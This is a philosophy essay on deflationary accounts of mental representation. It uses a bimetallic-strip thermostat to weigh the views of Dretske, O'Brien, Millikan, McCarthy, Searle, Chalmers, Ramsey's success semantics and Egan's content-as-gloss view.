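O'Brien thinks that Dretske picked out the wrong feature of the strip. Two relations hold between the strip and the temperature. One is causal, since changes in temperature cause changes in the strip. The other is an orderly correspondence, since the strip's curvature goes up and down in step with the temperature. In an actual thermostat the first produces the second, so O'Brien separates them with two counterfactuals:

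- If the curvature corresponded to the temperature without the temperature causing it, the thermostat would still control the furnace properly.
- If the temperature affected the strip without changing its curvature, so that the strip heated up but kept its shape, the thermostat would not work.

He concludes that correspondence, rather than the causal link, explains the thermostat's behaviour. Since correspondence is a kind of resemblance, he favours a theory on which vehicles represent things by resembling them, as the pattern of relations on a map resembles the pattern on the ground.

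O'Brien expects Dretske's defenders to object that indication, for Dretske, doesn't have to be causal and can be any covariation that isn't a coincidence. He replies that this turns Dretske's theory into something close to a resemblance theory. He gives the example of certain bacteria that need water without oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them towards magnetic north and so down into deeper water. The direction of the magnets corresponds to the direction of suitable water, even though magnetic north doesn't cause water to lack oxygen. This correspondence was enough for evolution to favour the magnets.

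The second counterfactual is convincing, but it shows less than O'Brien wants. A strip that heated up without bending would still carry information about the room in its own temperature. The thermostat would fail because its switch responds to the strip's shape, not its warmth. So the information has to be in a property that affects the user, which the minimal notion already requires. The thermostat also doesn't need the strip to track the temperature degree by degree. Some thermostats control heating well with a metal disc that snaps between two shapes, one when warm and the other when cool. O'Brien could say that two shapes still correspond to two ranges of temperature. But any state that varies reliably with a condition resembles it to that extent, so the two sides have little left to disagree about at this level.

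A different reply suits the deflationist better. In *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, Koch argues that if content consists in dispositions to behave, as O'Brien says, those dispositions already explain how content affects behaviour, and resemblance is only indirectly relevant. O'Brien answers in *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux* that something has to explain how a vehicle produces those dispositions. For example, the *Mona Lisa* makes people think of a dark-haired woman partly because it looks like one. He adds that if dispositions alone determined what a state represents, its content would be a product of those dispositions and couldn't help to cause them.

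This is a serious warning for anyone who thinks that representing the cold is just being disposed to heat the room. It applies less to the three-step definition, because that definition also requires the strip to vary with the temperature, and this relation helps explain why the thermostat's behaviour suits the room. O'Brien is right that this relation is needed, but the thermostat example doesn't show that it has to be resemblance.

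### A thermostat assembled by accident

Dretske's account makes representation depend on the past, while the minimal notion seems to depend only on how a system is disposed to act now. Philosophers usually test this difference with Davidson's Swampman story, quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996). Lightning destroys Davidson's body as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica goes home and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because it has never interacted with the things it appears to think about. Millikan also denies this, mainly because the replica has no evolutionary history. In Dretske's version, which *Teleosemantics and Swampman* recounts, a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. He holds that the duplicate's fuel gauge doesn't represent the level in the tank, because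 the gauge has no function.

Suppose a tornado passes over a scrapyard and leaves an exact duplicate of the standard thermostat on the wall of an empty hut, connected to a working furnace. On Lewis's view, exact duplicates have the same dispositions, so this one will also start its furnace at 19.5 °C. Dretske would have to say that its strip represents nothing, because nobody put it there for what it indicates.

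Millikan argues that history matters because, without it, there is no right or wrong way for a thing to work. She says the Swampman's organs function properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. If the magnet fell off the accidental thermostat, the furnace would switch on and off more often, but nothing would have gone wrong. This matters for the minimal notion because the third step of the definition requires the action to suit the condition *given what the system is for*, and the accidental thermostat is not obviously for anything.

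*What really lives in the swamp?* gives the best argument on the other side. In its thought experiment, one neuroscience laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Both would build the same models, including the same claims about representations, and the models would predict and explain equally well. If an explanation works just as well without a feature, it probably didn't rely on that feature. The argument applies even more easily to thermostats, since two engineers given the two devices would draw the same diagram and make the same predictions. Ludwig makes a similar point about people: if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons.

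Millikan would reply that the Swampman resembles human beings in general only by accident, so no science covers both. *What really lives in the swamp?* answers that its argument doesn't assume he belongs to any of the same kinds as us, and concerns only whether our explanations depend on history. Her reply is weak for thermostats in any case, because control engineering covers anything with the right sort of feedback, wherever it came from.

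So the disposition needs no history, but we need a standard for which actions are suitable. The feedback itself could supply one. The accidental thermostat resists departures from about 20 °C, so we could say that an action suits the cold if it helps to keep the room near that temperature. This would exclude a thermostat that a tornado had wired backwards, since it heats rooms that are already warm and doesn't keep them near any temperature. A lake that drains faster as it rises also resists changes in its level, but it wouldn't count as representing that level, because it has no separate part, like the thermostat's strip, that varies with the level and controls the outflow.

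The standard could also come from a very short history. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, many teleosemanticists (philosophers who explain content by function) require a structure's *continued presence* to result from a process that gives it a function. If a hiker moves into the hut and leaves the thermostat in place because it keeps the hut warm, the strip arguably meets this requirement from then on, although the device has not changed.

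The choice between these standards matters when a device steadily holds a temperature other than the intended one. Suppose someone builds a thermostat to hold a room at 20 °C, but a fault in the strip makes it hold the room at 31 °C. If the standard comes from design, the furnace responds wrongly when it comes on at 25 °C, but if it comes from the feedback alone, the response is correct because it helps keep the room at 31 °C. A deflationist who wants to do without history can therefore say that the accidental thermostat represents the cold, but will find it much harder to say that any thermostat misrepresents the temperature.

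## Features of mental representation that the minimal notion drops

Suppose a householder comes home, believes that the living room is cold and lights the stove. Across the hall, the strip in a thermostat bends to its contact and starts the furnace. Both the belief and the bent strip vary with the temperature and dispose something to warm a cold room, so both are minimal representations. But on the usual view of beliefs, hers has several features that the strip lacks:

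1. It is a state of a mind.
2. It is conscious, or can become conscious.
3. She understands it, because she knows what it is for a room to be cold.
4. Its content is a full proposition, something true or false that a sentence such as "The living room is cold" expresses.
5. It has parts that recombine, as words do. If she can think that the living room is colder than the kitchen, she can also think that the kitchen is colder than the living room.
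6. It plays a role in inference. If she also believes that the stove has been burning since noon, she may conclude that someone has left a window open.

The minimal notion drops these features by not requiring them. It still allows them, so her belief can have all six and be a minimal representation. The deflationist argues from parsimony that we may drop a feature if our explanation of why the furnace came on is just as good without it. A further question is what we lose by dropping it.

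### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed beliefs to a thermostat, though others deny that thermostats have mental states. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below its setting and off when the room is a degree above. On his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its only goal is for the room to be all right. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs.

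McCarthy called ascribing these beliefs to a thermostat legitimate but unnecessary for understanding it, and admitted that he defended the ascription partly as a provocation. He considered an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person. He had practical reasons for ascribing beliefs to more complicated machines. We often can't observe a program's exact state, and it may be easier to find a fault by asking which false belief the program has than by reading the code.

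McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, without first asking whether a machine has a mind. McCarthy (1983) later explained that if we put most human qualities into the definition of a mind, we will conclude that present machines have no minds, and then we can't use everyday psychology to understand them. He required that the beliefs we ascribe be consistent, change for good reasons such as new observations, and lead the system to do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe only as many as we need to account for the behaviour, so we should ascribe none to a stone. The three beliefs he ascribed to a thermostat meet these conditions. He thought ascribing them was modestly useful for a single thermostat but more useful for thermostats in general, because the beliefs stay the same across designs while the mechanisms differ.

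He gave an example from his own house, where it had become too hot upstairs because a stuck valve kept a controller from turning off the hot water. The upstairs thermostat did not mistakenly believe that it was too cold there, and the furnace's thermostat did not mistakenly believe that the water was too cold.

This is a sensible way to look for a fault, but we can do it without mentioning beliefs. We can check whether the upstairs thermostat was in the state that calls for heat, then whether the furnace's thermostat was, and then whether the valve had moved. We can also explain the standard thermostat's switching without supposing that the strip's state belongs to a mind. When we leave out beliefs, we lose a large set of expectations. For example, if we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we can guess what she would say if asked and whether she might fetch a jumper. Almost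 none of these expectations carry over to a thermostat, so the loss there is small. This also suggests that McCarthy's ascription fails his own test, since we learn much more from "believes that the room is too cold" when it is said of a person than when it is said of a thermostat.

### Searle's reply

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) attacked strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He quoted McCarthy's remark that thermostats have beliefs and argued that, taken seriously, it would mean "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that our children do. Searle wrote that real beliefs have propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, and that they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He concluded that the thermostat was not a candidate for having such beliefs.

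Searle acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. He thought that the study of the mind starts with facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies them is false. He added that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere, and strong AI could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. Searle also thought that this distinction has to be intrinsic to the systems, because otherwise anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as not.

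In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he didn't think telephones and light switches have beliefs. He held that we can usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, we might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared including thermostats among systems with beliefs to including 0 and 1 among the numbers, even though we wouldn't need numbers if we only dealt with empty sets and single things.

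Searle has the stronger argument about belief in this exchange. The child may need to think of the thermostat as having beliefs, but a heating engineer doesn't, so whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat depends on who is doing it. That kind of usefulness doesn't show that the thermostat literally believes anything.

But the deflationist already agrees that thermostats have no beliefs, and doesn't offer the minimal notion as a way to tell minds from livers. The deflationist is also closer to Searle than to McCarthy on the demand for something intrinsic, because whether a thermostat's metal strip closes the contact in a cold room doesn't depend on what anyone knows about thermostats. It also isn't so damaging if the notion applies widely. Searle's list of absurd believers includes the electric light switch, which seems to satisfy the three-step definition for the same reason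 as the thermostat's dial. Its position varies with whether someone wants light, and disposes the lamp to shine when they do. The deflationist can accept that the switch has a minimal representation, and that such representations are very common, without the absurdity of saying that it has a belief.

Searle raises a more serious problem for the deflationist when he discusses why people say that an automatic door "knows when to open". He thinks they say it because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally lend them our own intentionality by metaphor. If the same is true whenever a machine seems to represent something, then the strip in a thermostat doesn't literally represent the cold either. The deflationist can answer that the strip literally varies with the temperature and literally controls the furnace. However, the deflationist's definition of representation also mentions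 what the thermostat is for, so this answer is incomplete unless that purpose can come from something other than us, such as the feedback.

### Understanding and consciousness

McCarthy and Searle agree that the thermostat understands nothing. McCarthy wrote that it believes the room is too cold, but that there is no need to say it understands the concept of "too cold". He and Searle disagree about whether a thing can have beliefs without understanding.

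Searle's paper is famous for the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

A deflationist can accept that conclusion. A variant of the experiment is harder for the deflationist, because it adds the connections to the world that the minimal notion depends on. Searle put the room inside a robot. Some of the symbols the man receives come from a television camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he knows nothing about the camera or the limbs. Searle held that the robot has no intentional states and simply moves as its wiring and program make it move.

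Suppose this robot walks round a table. Certain symbols reach the man only when there is a table ahead, and their arrival disposes the robot to turn. On the minimal notion, they represent the table for the robot, although nobody inside it understands them. Searle would have to say that they are not about the table. The thought experiment supports him only if a state can't be about something unless somebody understands it, and the deflationist denies this. Searle also held that we no longer have a reason to ascribe intentionality to a robot once we can explain its behaviour in another way. This is the better argument against the minimal notion, because it doesn't assume that representations must be understood. It resembles the earlier objection that the strip, the magnet and the current already explain why the furnace came on.

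The minimal notion drops the flexibility that comes with having a concept. A thermostat can switch on the heating without understanding "too cold", but someone who understands it can also apply it to soup, or realise that a room may be too cold for a newborn baby and comfortable for a dinner party.

The switching doesn't need consciousness either. If the strip felt the cold, the furnace would still come on at 19.5 °C. Even in people, a belief doesn't have to be conscious all the time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. Some philosophers would reply that only a creature that is sometimes conscious can have beliefs, but that condition applies only to beliefs, and the strip has none. If we drop consciousness from the account, we can't say what it is like to be cold,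 so we leave out much of why a person cares about the temperature of a room.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) likewise set consciousness aside when they ask how the outputs of AI systems get their content. In their main example, an imaginary neural network gives a mortgage applicant the number 550, and she wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. They think existing theories of content are too closely modelled on human beings to answer her question, so they try to remove the features that apply only to humans. But they still want to explain what the number means, which is more than a disposition to reject her application.

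### Propositions, recombination and inference

We usually give the strip's content as a sentence, "The room is below 19.5 °C". McCarthy warned that the internal structure of such a sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. The strip has no separate parts that stand for the room and for being cold. It still turns on the furnace, so the switching doesn't require a state with the structure of a proposition.

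For other systems, the loss can be serious. Chalmers considers an AI system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. From this alone, we can't tell whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We need to know the whole proposition and whether the system aims at it or merely supposes it.

Recombination matters when there are many things to represent. In a house with ten rooms, there are 90 possible facts of the form "room X is colder than room Y" (10 × 9). A system with a reading for each room and one way of comparing any two readings can represent all 90 with eleven parts. If the parts couldn't recombine, it would need a separate detector for each fact. The standard thermostat deals with one room and one threshold, so it has nothing to recombine.

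As McCarthy said, the thermostat also lacks inference. When his valve stuck, the controller couldn't turn off the hot water. It didn't know this, so it neither reported the failure nor allowed for it. McCarthy's household turned off the whole system, let the house cool, and then let both floors warm up together. The heating system was physically capable of doing the same, but to work out that it should, it would have had to combine the fact that it had tried to stop the water with the fact that the water was still flowing. A standard thermostat doesn't need such reasoning as long as the furnace works.

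A deflationist can add propositional structure, recombination and inference back to the minimal notion for systems that need them, and none of these features obviously requires a mind. McCarthy expected that a better heating controller would know whether its actions had succeeded.

Some other features of the householder's belief are harder to drop, even when the notion is applied to a thermostat. Unlike a tree ring, her belief can be wrong. Her belief that the room is cold can also change without her wish to be warm changing, and vice versa, whereas a closed switch seems to act partly as a belief and partly as a wish. She can also think about last night's frost or tomorrow's, while the thermostat's metal strip responds only to the current temperature of the air around it.

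### Chalmers's generalized propositional attitudes

Chalmers takes a position between McCarthy's and Searle's. A *propositional attitude* is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition. Believing that it is hot outside and wanting it to be hot outside are different attitudes towards the same proposition. People usually take beliefs and desires to be mental, so they disagree about whether AI systems have any. Chalmers proposes to describe AI systems using *generalized propositional attitudes*, which do not require a mind.

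Chalmers's simple case is a thermostat, which may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and aims at the temperature being 70 degrees. He generalizes the contents as well as the attitudes. A mouse's map-like representation of places isn't structured like a sentence, but he counts it too, since the places may or may not be as the map shows them.

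Chalmers drops mind, consciousness and understanding, as the minimal notion does. He doesn't require recombination, since he allows attitudes in systems with nothing like an inner language. But he keeps propositional content in a looser form, as something true or false that a theorist can specify even if no sentence captures it. He also keeps a little of representation's role in inference. He expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that a system does what it believes will bring about what it wants, so a model and a goal have to combine to produce an action. This also requires separating the model from the goal, which the three-step definition doesn't.

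The standard thermostat's switch treats a room at 12 °C and a room at 18 °C alike, because in both cases the strip has closed the contact. On the minimal notion, the strip therefore represents only that the room is below 19.5 °C. Chalmers's description, "the temperature is now 60 degrees", is too precise for it. That description would be right for a heater that stored the reading as a number and ran harder the further the room was below its target. Chalmers accepts that it takes work to define exactly when a system has an attitude of this kind.

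### Is the dispute only about a word?

A critic could accept all of this and still ask why we should call the strip's state a *representation*. The state belongs to no mind, nobody has to understand it, and it plays no part in reasoning. Calling it a control state would prevent anyone from mistaking it for a thought.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that pass numbers from one simple process to another. Müller reports that Brooks denied these numbers were representations, even implicit ones, because the robots used no variables or rules and made no choices. Müller replies that some of the robots' inner states could be said to represent the world, since they depend on the states of the sensors. He and Brooks don't seem to disagree about how the robots work.

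In *Verbal disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposes testing such cases by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything that bears on the original question. If they don't, the dispute was probably verbal. Without the word "representation", Brooks and a deflationist could agree that some of the robot's states vary with its surroundings and change what it is disposed to do, and that the robot uses no variables, which would leave them little to argue about. According to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over.

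The dispute between McCarthy and Searle is also partly verbal. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions close to "belief", and that the question of which one is really belief is at least partly verbal. A thermostat could have beliefs in McCarthy's thin sense and none in Searle's. But McCarthy and Searle would still have a substantive disagreement about whether thermostats and people belong in one series, as 0 and 1 belong with the larger numbers.

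The deflationist's first reason for keeping the word "representation" is that it still excludes some systems. Suppose a clock turns on a furnace at six every evening, which happens to be when the house gets cold. Its behaviour may match a thermostat's for weeks. If someone opens a window at noon in January, the thermostat turns on the furnace and the clock doesn't, because no state of the clock varies with the temperature. The term "control state" would cover both devices, so we would need another word to mark the difference. Requiring a state that varies with the temperature also separates the minimal notion from the instrumentalism Shea describes, for which the right pattern of behaviour is enough.

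That reason justifies having some word, but not necessarily "representation". A better reason to use that word would be that the thermostat's states and the householder's beliefs obey some of the same generalisations. One candidate is that a system given a misleading reading will do what would have suited the condition the reading indicates. This is true of a thermostat with a candle under it and of a householder who trusts a faulty thermometer. If there are many informative generalisations like this, the shared word picks out a real similarity, but if there are only one or two, it will probably mislead people into expecting more.

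There might also be a better explanation that doesn't involve representation. In *Are minimal representations still representations?*, Gallagher argues that the minimal notions proposed by Mark Rowlands, Michael Wheeler and Andy Clark do not apply to action itself. He prefers to explain action by continuous, two-way causal influence between the parts of a self-organising system. A similar explanation of heating would describe how the room affects the strip, the strip affects the furnace and the furnace affects the room, without treating any of them as representing another. If this explains as much as the deflationist's description does, then the deflationist is wrong about what explaining action requires, whatever words we use.

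The argument against machine agency can also be stated without the word "representation". The deflationist's version of the first premise is then that anything that acts has inner states that vary with its surroundings and dispose it to act in ways that suit those surroundings. A critic who thinks action also requires understanding, or the ability to draw inferences, will say this premise is incomplete.

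## What the state is about, and when it is wrong

Suppose someone puts a candle under the standard thermostat in a room at 12 °C. The candle warms the strip to 24 °C, so the contact stays open and the furnace stays off while the room gets colder. Suppose instead that a spark welds the strip to the contact. The furnace is still running when the room reaches 27 °C, because the strip can't pull free.

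In the candle case, every part of the thermostat works as it should, so it seems natural to say that the strip misrepresents the room as warm. In the weld case, a part is broken, and it is less clear that anything in the thermostat still represents the room. The strip no longer moves into and out of contact as the temperature changes, so it fails the second step of the minimal definition, and the weld is a malfunction rather than a misrepresentation. The needle of a fuel gauge with a jammed float still has content, because the printed dial gives its position a meaning. If the weld were instead in a relay at the furnace, the strip would still bend back at 20.5 °C. It would then represent the room correctly, and only the furnace would be at fault.

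A purely dispositional account has trouble explaining why either case is an error. A thermostat is disposed to leave the furnace off when its strip is warm, whatever has warmed it, so it leaves the furnace off when the candle warms the strip. A welded thermostat is disposed to run the furnace at any temperature, and it does. A complete list of what each device would do in every circumstance would include these results without marking them as mistakes.

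The causes of the strip's warm state don't settle what the state is about. Egan raises the same problem for theories on which an inner state means *cat* because cats cause it. A large rat on a dark night may also cause that state. To call this a mistake, the theory has to explain why the state means *cat* and not *cat or large rat on a dark night*, since the rat makes the second description true. Similarly, if the open contact means "the room is warm or there is a candle underneath", the thermostat in the cold room is right. So we can't say when a state is wrong until we know what it is about. The deflationist can't do without error, either. In a passage that Egan quotes, Dretske argues that only a system able to get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

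### Four readings of one strip

The strip's state could be about at least four things: its own temperature, the temperature of the air beside it, the temperature of the room, or whether anyone needs heat. These usually change together, but in each of the following situations some change without the others. The table shows whether the strip would be right or wrong under each interpretation.

| Situation | The strip itself | The air beside it | The room | The need for heat |
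|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candle under the strip in a cold room | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sunlight on the case in a cold room | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A cold room while everyone is on holiday | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The minimal definition excludes the first reading because it requires the condition to be outside the part that represents it. The definition also counts against the second reading, because leaving the furnace off suits a warm room but not a cold room with a little warm air beside the thermostat. Choosing between the last two readings is harder, since running the furnace suits both a cold room and a need for heat. One reason to prefer the cold room is that the strip bends in the cold whether or not anyone is home.

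Daniel Dennett raised a more radical doubt. With a different sensor and a different output, a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. From the mechanism alone, we can tell that it registers something as too high or too low, but not what. Dennett's remedy was to imagine giving the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It might also choose and buy the boiler's fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation fits, though Dennett thought others would always remain possible in principle.

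This doubt applies more to the switch than to the bimetal strip, which responds to temperature and not to water levels. Dennett also allowed that a simple thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because it is fastened to that boiler, and a deflationist can likewise use actual connections to help fix content. His remedy also helps with the four readings. Suppose a thermostat has sensors in three corners of the room and acts on the middle of the three temperatures. With a candle under one sensor, they register 24 °C, 12 °C and 12 °C, so the furnace comes on. The state that starts the furnace no longer tracks the air beside any one sensor, which makes the room a better candidate for what it is about. The thermostat can still be wrong if candles heat two of the sensors.

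### Content from success

We can also work out what a state is about by asking when the actions it causes would succeed, instead of asking what causes the state. This idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who took the beliefs of animals without language to be dispositions to act (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Frank Ramsey*, 2019). His example, in "Facts and Propositions" (1927), was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. In a passage quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), Ramsey says that the chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so we might call it a belief that they are poisonous, and the belief is true if they are.

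In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory, now called *success semantics*. In this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it causes, together with a desire, will fulfil that desire. Robert Stalnaker had already given related definitions of desire and belief, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes. Someone desires a thing if they are disposed to do what would generally lead to it, supposing their beliefs were true. They believe a thing if they are disposed to do what would generally fulfil their desires, supposing that this belief and their others were true.

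None of these definitions requires consciousness or understanding, so they appeal to deflationists. But Stalnaker's two definitions depend on each other, so we need a goal from outside them before we can work out any contents. For the thermostat, we can start with the householder's goal of keeping the room between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C.

1. A closed contact runs the furnace. This serves the goal if the room is at 12 °C, and does no harm if it is at 20 °C. If the room is already above 20.5 °C, running the furnace makes things worse. So the closed contact represents that the room is not above 20.5 °C.
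2. An open contact leaves the furnace off. This serves the goal unless the room is below 19.5 °C. So the open contact represents that the room is not below 19.5 °C.

These contents are weaker than "the room is below 19.5 °C", which becomes false once the furnace has warmed the room a little, even though the contact is still closed. But they match the information the switch carries when the thermostat is working and only the room's air warms the strip, so under those conditions the thermostat is never wrong.

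With the candle under the thermostat, the open contact is wrong, because it represents that the room is not below 19.5 °C when the room is at 12 °C. The thermostat still does what it is disposed to do, but this no longer achieves the goal. The content can't be "the room is warm or there is a candle underneath", because leaving the furnace off doesn't achieve the goal when the room is cold and there is a candle underneath.

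Taken alone, this test would also count the welded contact as misrepresenting the room. Suppose someone removed the thermostat and wired the furnace to run all the time. Running the furnace would serve the goal only when the room was not too warm, so by the same test the wire would always represent the room as not too warm. That is hard to accept, which is a reason to keep the requirement that a representation vary with what it represents. Under that requirement, the candle causes a misrepresentation but the weld does not.

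### Whether the furnace has fuel

Running the furnace won't warm the room if the fuel tank is empty. So if the content of the closed contact has to guarantee success, it must be something like "the room is not above 20.5 °C, the furnace has fuel, the wires are intact, the flue is clear and the windows are in place". A thermostat in a freezing house with an empty tank would then be misrepresenting its surroundings, even though its strip had responded correctly to the cold.

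The same problem arises for people. In Nanay's example, someone believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard and goes to get them. All the beliefs behind the action are true, but the cupboard is locked. Whyte's answer was that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and that this belief is false when the cupboard is locked. Nanay replies that people may not need such a belief to be motivated, because failing to believe in an obstacle is different from believing that there is none, and people often act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. If the belief is instead defined as whatever belief would guarantee success, it does so by definition and the theory is uninformative. Whyte's answer also would not work for a thermostat, which has no further state that could play the part of this belief.

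A better reply extends the standard answer to a related objection. The objection is that an action's success depends on several beliefs at once, and the answer is to compare many actions that share one belief. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard might lead someone to fetch them, to send a child to the kitchen, or to leave cookies off a shopping list. Each action also depends on other beliefs, but these differ from case to case. The shared belief is true under the condition that all the actions need in order to succeed. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations.

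González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that we can never be sure the same method removes every obstacle. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If they cook pasta in it, they may fail because the pasta is rotten. If they use it to mark 100 °C on a thermometer, rotten pasta doesn't matter, but enough salt in the water will spoil the result. Comparing the two actions removes both obstacles, but very low air pressure would ruin both actions, and so would someone knocking over the pot. However many actions we compare, they may all depend on some other condition that isn't part of the belief.

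González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is especially pressing for young children and animals, which do only a few things with each representation. It is even worse for the standard thermostat, whose closed contact does only one thing. If we also connected the contact to electric shutters, so that it closed them whenever it ran the furnace, the content would no longer include the fuel, because the shutters don't need it. But both devices need electricity, so "the power is on" would remain. Ramsey meant his suggestion for simple beliefs, not for those that people express in words, and Nanay proposes returning to a similar restriction. The theory is therefore most plausible for simple states, which is awkward because the comparison works best for states that guide many actions.

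In his version, Simon Blackburn looks for what explains an action's success when it succeeds, without requiring truth to guarantee success. He suggests that we might leave general background conditions, such as oxygen and gravity, out of the explanation. González de Prado Salas objects that what belongs in an explanation depends on who wants it. Someone studying aerodynamics will mention the state of the air when explaining how a bird caught an insect, though most people won't. During a fuel shortage, a householder might well say that the house is warm because there is oil in the tank.

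The minimal definition excludes the fuel more simply, even though the furnace needs fuel to succeed. It requires a representation to vary with what it represents, and the strip bends the same way whether the tank is full or empty. A strict defender of success semantics can't use this answer, because using it means admitting that success conditions alone don't fix content, but the deflationist never claimed that they did. The strip also varies with the candle, but the success requirement excludes the candle because its heat doesn't make leaving the furnace off suitable. The temperature of the room meets both requirements, though the temperature of the half of the room nearest the thermostat would meet them almost as well.

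### Content as a gloss

Egan denies that we have to find the one thing that a state is really about. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her book from January 2026, makes three claims:

1. We can treat a state as a representation without supposing that it stands in some special relation to what it is about.
2. Its content is not essential to it. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
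3. People always ascribe content for a purpose. The content is a *gloss*, an informal description of features that are not themselves about anything.

Egan thinks the explanation comes from a theory that describes the inner states, what they cause, the mathematical function they compute, and which conditions in the normal environment reliably go with them. For the thermostat, the theory would include the fact that the strip is normally about as warm as the room, which explains why the thermostat usually works and why it fails when there is a candle underneath. Ascribing content then lets us sort what happens into accurate and mistaken cases, but she holds that a state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

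Egan's main example is a frog that catches flies with its tongue. The inner state that triggers the tongue correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things, and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these it represents. She thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. We may choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain how the state helps it survive, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the mechanism works. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it makes a mistake on the first two interpretations but not on the third.

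We can treat the thermostat the same way. Someone asking why the family is cold will say that the strip represents the temperature of the room, and that the candle has made it wrong. A technician testing the strip on a bench may say that it represents the temperature of the air around it, and that its response to a candle shows that it is working. Egan's view lets us accept both descriptions, which makes the indeterminacy harmless, but it also means that whether the thermostat is wrong depends on why we are describing it.

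In the comments on Egan's summary, a reader, Wolfgang, asked how a theorist could pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting the states. Egan answered that the theorist starts with an ability, looks for conditions that correlate with its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the inner states track, without assuming an interpretation of those states. Wolfgang replied that this proved his point, because calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, when we could describe the same processes in purely chemical terms. He also argued that if our purposes decide which correlations matter, they affect the whole theory, not only the gloss. Egan agreed that theorists use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but denied that their explanation must therefore use it too.

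Egan is right about that inference. We can explain why a thermostat was wrong about the room by mentioning only a candle, a strip and an open circuit. But Wolfgang is right that something has to single out this case as a failure. Physically, a strip over a candle is behaving normally, and we look for a fault only because somebody wanted a warm room. The minimal definition depends on a purpose in the same way, because it requires an action to suit a condition.

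Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that the theory beneath the gloss has its own indeterminacy problem. Egan says that the states of an adding device represent numbers. Facchin points out that if the device adds numbers from 1 to 9, we can also interpret its states as standing for American presidents in order of office, so that when it goes from 7 and 9 to 16, it goes from Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. He takes Egan to hold that the mathematical contents, at least, are really there. The objection is less serious for Egan's 2026 summary, where she gives mathematical contents a pragmatic rationale too and sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector.

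Facchin also thinks that some errors can't be explained without ordinary content. His cases are *adversarial examples*, inputs that a neural network misclassifies, often because someone has altered them slightly to cause the error. The network computes the same function as always, so a purely mathematical description contains no mistake. Egan could reply that the alteration breaks the usual link between the network's states and what is in the picture, just as the candle breaks the link between the strip and the room. This would explain the output, but calling it a *mis*classification assumes that it is about what is in the picture, and on her view that content comes from the gloss.

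Others accept much of what Egan says about science but resist her conclusion about representation. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, notes that if scientific explanations may mention only causes, the absence of aboutness relations from them is not a discovery. So we can be deflationary about how scientists talk without being deflationary about representation itself, which may belong to the separate practice of giving reasons. A householder's belief that the room is cold could then still count as a representation, since she can give reasons for it, but this argument doesn't support saying the same of the strip's state, because the strip can't give reasons.

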